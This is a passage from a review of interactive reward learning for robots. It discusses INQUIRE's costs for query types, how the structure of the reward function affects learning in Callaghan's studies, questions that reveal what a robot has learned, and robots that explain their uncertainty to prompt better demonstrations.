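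The INQUIRE paper also points out that people make different mistakes with different types of question. A clumsy demonstration may still complete the task, whereas a mistaken thumbs-down gives the learner the opposite of the intended feedback. INQUIRE's single $\beta$ can't represent this difference, so the paper suggests a separate value for each type. It also notes that INQUIRE can't choose the state from which it asks. It has to ask from the robot's current state, even if a demonstration from another state would be much more useful.

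The costs should also be based on evidence from people. Fitzgerald and colleagues present theirs only as an example and expect the right values to vary with the setting. They gave demonstrations the highest cost, but participants in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* found Showing among the easiest. If a designer kept the cost of a preference at 10 but cut that of a demonstration to 5, the demonstration in the earlier example would beat the preference by 0.37 to 0.23.

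### When the reward has the wrong shape

INQUIRE assumes that a weighted sum of features can express what the teacher wants. If speed is a feature, its weight can make faster always better or slower always better, but it can't express a preference for a moderate speed. The pizza task avoided this problem because its designers included a feature for how far the gap between toppings was from 4 cm.

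Callaghan, who had also worked on INQUIRE, compared three ways of building the reward function. The Comparative version learns only weights. The Comparative+Specific version also learns a target value for each feature:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_i \omega_i \, e^{-|\hat{\phi}_i - \phi_i(\xi)|}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of its feature $i$, and $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the learner's estimate of the value the teacher wants. The reward falls as the feature moves away from that target in either direction. The Grid version, a compromise, fixes three targets for each feature (its minimum, middle and maximum) and learns a weight for each target.

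In simulation, Callaghan paired each type of learner with all three types of oracle teacher. The table shows the average final scores for arranging a pizza with six features when the learner chose its own interaction types by information gain. A higher score means the learner's pizza was closer to the teacher's ideal.

| Teacher's reward | Comparative learner | Grid learner | Comparative+Specific learner |
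|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.960 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.705 |
| Comparative+Specific | 0.952 | 0.803 | 0.926 |

Learners usually did best when their reward had the same structure as the teacher's. The exception is the last row, where the Comparative learner did slightly better, but the gap is small compared with the variation between the ten sessions. In the lander task with three features, the structure made little difference.

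In six of the nine pairings in the same experiment, learners that asked only for demonstrations scored higher than those that chose between interaction types. They tied in two and scored lower in one. The test favoured demonstrations, because the score measured how closely the learner matched the teacher's ideal pizza, and a demonstration from this oracle nearly shows that pizza. Callaghan also warns against designing for demonstrations alone, because the teacher's effort and frustration matter too.

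Callaghan then ran a study with 11 people, each of whom taught both tasks to a Comparative and a Comparative+Specific learner, with ten queries per session. The two learners did about equally well on pizzas, but the Comparative+Specific learner was better at landing, and the Comparative learner's landings seemed to get worse during the session. Callaghan concludes that the study supports matching the learner's reward structure to the teacher's, but the evidence is thin because nobody knew the structure of the participants' own preferences.

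The study exposed a practical problem with information gain. Optimising new lander trajectories took minutes per query, too long for a person to wait, so the learners used a stored set of 2,200. In the earlier simulations, which generated trajectories as they went, the learners had almost always asked for demonstrations of a landing. With the stored set they asked for a wider mix, and the same change appeared when Callaghan reran the simulations with that set. The best type of question therefore depended partly on which trajectories the program had available.

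Participants also watched a replay of how each learner's behaviour had changed and said whether it appeared to have learned the goal. For pizzas, 8 of 11 people (73%) at least somewhat agreed that the Comparative learner had, compared with 6 of 11 (55%) for the Comparative+Specific learner.

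## Feedback in both directions, and tests with real teachers

The participants in Callaghan's study had to watch a replay to judge whether a learner had picked up their goal. Going by its subtitle, "Knowledge Sharing via Mutual Feedback", Koppol's 2023 dissertation covers feedback from the learner to the teacher. HARP Lab announced the defence without a summary, but its other news shows that colleagues were also working on feedback to people. Four days before Koppol's proposal, her fellow student Mike Lee proposed a thesis on teaching people an agent's reward function through demonstrations, in which a person watches the machine's behaviour and infers what it is meant to maximise.

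In the formal description of teaching in Koppol's 2021 paper, the teacher has some information about the learner's current parameters, but the experiment couldn't test whether this helps.

Showing teachers what the learner has learned would probably help them teach. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) describes the teacher's mental model of the learner, including what the learner does and doesn't know, as an important part of how people teach. Suppose a lander has learned to touch down upright but has no information about how fast to descend. A teacher who can't see this may use the next demonstration to keep the craft level and give little attention to its speed.

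### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

A robot can keep its teacher informed through the questions it asks. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey use the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned to put each plate on the stack, but not how high above the table to carry it. It might ask about height by showing the person two trajectories that both miss the stack. The answer would help the robot, but the person would probably conclude that it hadn't learned where plates go.

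To avoid such questions, the robot needs a summary of its own learning and a model of how people interpret its questions. For the summary, it finds the best trajectory for each set of weights that is still plausible. It then records the average ($\mu$) and standard deviation ($\sigma$) of every feature across those trajectories in a list called $z$. A small standard deviation means that the robot has largely settled how to handle that feature.

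The model of the person assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the averages and standard deviations of the features in question $Q$. The closer they are to $z$, the more likely the person thinks a robot with that summary is to ask the question.

In the dishes example, suppose the robot's best trajectories all have a stacking distance of 0, and their heights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. One possible question shows two trajectories that both reach the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8. Their averages and standard deviations exactly match those of the robot's best trajectories, so the exponential is 1. In another question, the two heights are the same but both plates end up a distance of 1 from the stack, and the exponential falls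 to 0.37.

These two questions have the same information gain. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so missing the stack lowers the reward of both trajectories in the second question by the same amount, and their rewards still differ only because of height. A learner that considers only information gain may therefore ask the misleading question.

Habibian and colleagues give it one by adding a second term. The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

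$$IG(Q) + \lambda \, b_H(z^*)$$

where $z^*$ is the robot's actual summary and $b_H(z^*)$ is how strongly the modelled person believes in that summary after the last $k$ questions. The designer sets $\lambda$, the importance of being understood. If the teacher answers consistently, each new answer adds less information, so the second term gradually takes over and the questions become more revealing. Taken to an extreme, this would be useless for learning. A robot that was almost certain of everything would show two nearly identical trajectories, which would convey its confidence but make the person's choice uninformative.

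The first test of the method used 100 simulated users, who answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. Users learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only for information gain than from random ones. The robot learned about as slowly from questions chosen only to reveal its learning as it did from random ones. The combined method worked well for both the users and the robot. Users needed to remember only the last three questions, though remembering just one was not enough. The simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula the robot used to choose them, so the test shows what the method can achieve if that formula describes people correctly.

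### What people concluded from the questions

An online survey of 50 people tested the formula. Participants watched a robot arm ask about three preferences: how high it should move, how far it should stay from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, they rated how well the robot seemed to understand each preference. In some sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in others about both height and distance from the ball. In both cases, participants rated the robot's understanding lower for the preferences it was unsure about (p below 0.001), although nobody had told them which those were.

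In a second survey, also of 50 people, it made no significant difference whether each question conveyed the robot's uncertainty about one preference or about all three at once. The researchers expect that showing everything at once may stop working with more than three preferences.

A study with ten people compared revealing questions with ordinary ones, which the surveys hadn't done. The participants taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They did each task twice, once with questions chosen for information gain alone and once with the combined method, and answered eight questions each time. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the uncertain parts of the task (p below 0.01 for each).

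The robot's final behaviour matched their wishes about equally well under both methods, but with only ten people, the study could have missed a modest difference. The p-values may also be too small, because the analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as separate observations. The statistical tests have 78 degrees of freedom for error, but there would be only nine if each person counted once per method.

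The difference in ease matters for Koppol's taxonomy because both robots asked the same type of question. Each had people choose between two trajectories, which is the Sorting archetype, with the same query size and number of possible responses. A cost fixed for each interaction type, like the ones in INQUIRE, would not reflect this difference, which depends on which trajectories the robot shows.

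A further study tested whether people could tell when the robot had failed to learn something. Ten new participants taught it to put a cup on a shelf, but the researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen by the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, but not which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen for information gain, they were unsure about all three, which leaves a teacher unable to tell whether to continue or what to teach.

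### A robot that says what it is unsure of

A robot can also state its uncertainty in words. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, apply this to demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The path passes a laptop, sometimes closely and sometimes farther away. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too focused on keeping it upright to control the distance.

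The problem is easier to see in their version of the Boltzmann-rational teacher. It replaces the single reliability parameter $\beta$ with a separate one for each feature:

$$P(t) \propto e^{\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(t)}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how carefully the teacher attends to feature $i$, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. Only their product affects the probabilities, so a weight of 2 with a $\beta_i$ of 0.1 predicts the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.2 with a $\beta_i$ of 1. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether a feature has little influence because the teacher hardly cares about it or because the teacher isn't attending to it closely.

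The robot therefore tries to change what the teacher attends to. It works as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that people control carefully should vary little.
2. Compare this variation with simulated trajectories that either pursue the feature or ignore it, and identify the features that the teacher probably neglected. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task.
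3. Name the neglected features, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
4. Learn the weights from all the demonstrations, assuming a high $\beta_i$ for the named features in the new ones and for the other features in the original ones.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then received up to five more demonstrations. When one feature was neglected, asking about the feature the robot had identified worked better than asking about random ones. When two were neglected, this still worked better, but how much better depended on which two.

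Twelve people then demonstrated tasks by guiding a real robot arm by hand. The robot requested these demonstrations in three ways. In the unguided form, it just asked for them. In the rollout form, it first performed the task as it had learned it, so that the person could look for faults. In the explanation form, it named the feature it was unsure of. Each participant did two tasks with each form and gave three demonstrations per task.

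| Form of request | Average change in reward | Workload rating | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The change in reward measures whether the new demonstrations led the robot to choose better trajectories. A change of 1 would equal the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the test set, so the gain from explanations was about 2% of that gap. The other two forms made the robot's choices slightly worse, and explanations did significantly better than either. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

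The experiment simplified the robot's task in two ways. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify it from real people's demonstrations. The researchers also told everyone in advance that all four features mattered, including the laptop, so the study couldn't test whether the method distinguishes indifference from inattention.

Even so, the workload ratings are relevant to Koppol's question of how demanding teaching is for people. A researcher comparing the three requests by effort alone would have had no clear reason to choose between them, although they led to different learned rewards. Designers can use ratings like those in the 2021 study to identify a tiring or awkward interaction, but they also have to check what the machine learns from it.

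### How much a simple model of the teacher can do

A separate $\beta$ for each feature makes the Boltzmann-rational teacher more realistic but still simplified. Merker and colleagues treat attention as either high or low and assume that it stays the same throughout a set of demonstrations, though they acknowledge that it may shift within a single movement. They chose the high and low values by tuning them on simulated feedback rather than measuring people.

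Their study shows how much the learner's assumptions about people's attention can matter. When the learner used a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature, the demonstrations that followed an explanation improved the reward by 0.021. When it gave the same demonstrations equal weight for every feature, the reward fell by 0.017.

That result also complicates the case for explanations. When the researchers applied the separate values to all three forms of request, the differences between the forms were no longer significant, so much of the measured benefit came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. Explanations are still useful because they justify using those values. After an unguided request, the robot can't predict what the person will concentrate on, so it has no good basis for using them.

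Participants' reports suggest that the explanation directed their attention. In 12 of the 24 tasks that followed an explanation, people said they had emphasised only the named feature. They said this about the neglected feature in one of the 24 tasks that followed a rollout and in none of the unguided tasks. After an explanation, the demonstrations also varied more in the features that the robot hadn't named. A model with two levels of attention describes a person crudely, but it is more accurate when the robot has just told that person what to attend to.

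This is a good argument for keeping simple models if the interaction makes their assumptions roughly true. The argument is weaker when the teacher is tired or ignores the request, because the learner will still treat the teacher as paying close attention to the named feature and may draw the wrong conclusion with more confidence.

People also differed in the kind of feedback they found useful. Some participants liked the rollout because it gave them a specific movement to correct. Others liked being told where to focus, while one who preferred no guidance said that knowing exactly what confused the robot made them think more about how to correct it. The researchers suggest letting teachers respond with comparisons or in their own words. In October 2025, the International Journal of Robotics Research accepted a paper on reward learning from comparative language feedback, according to LIRA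 Lab, the group that produced it.

They also suggest that the robot ask whether an uncertain feature matters before it requests any demonstrations. If the person says the distance to the laptop doesn't matter, they don't have to guide the arm past it three more times.
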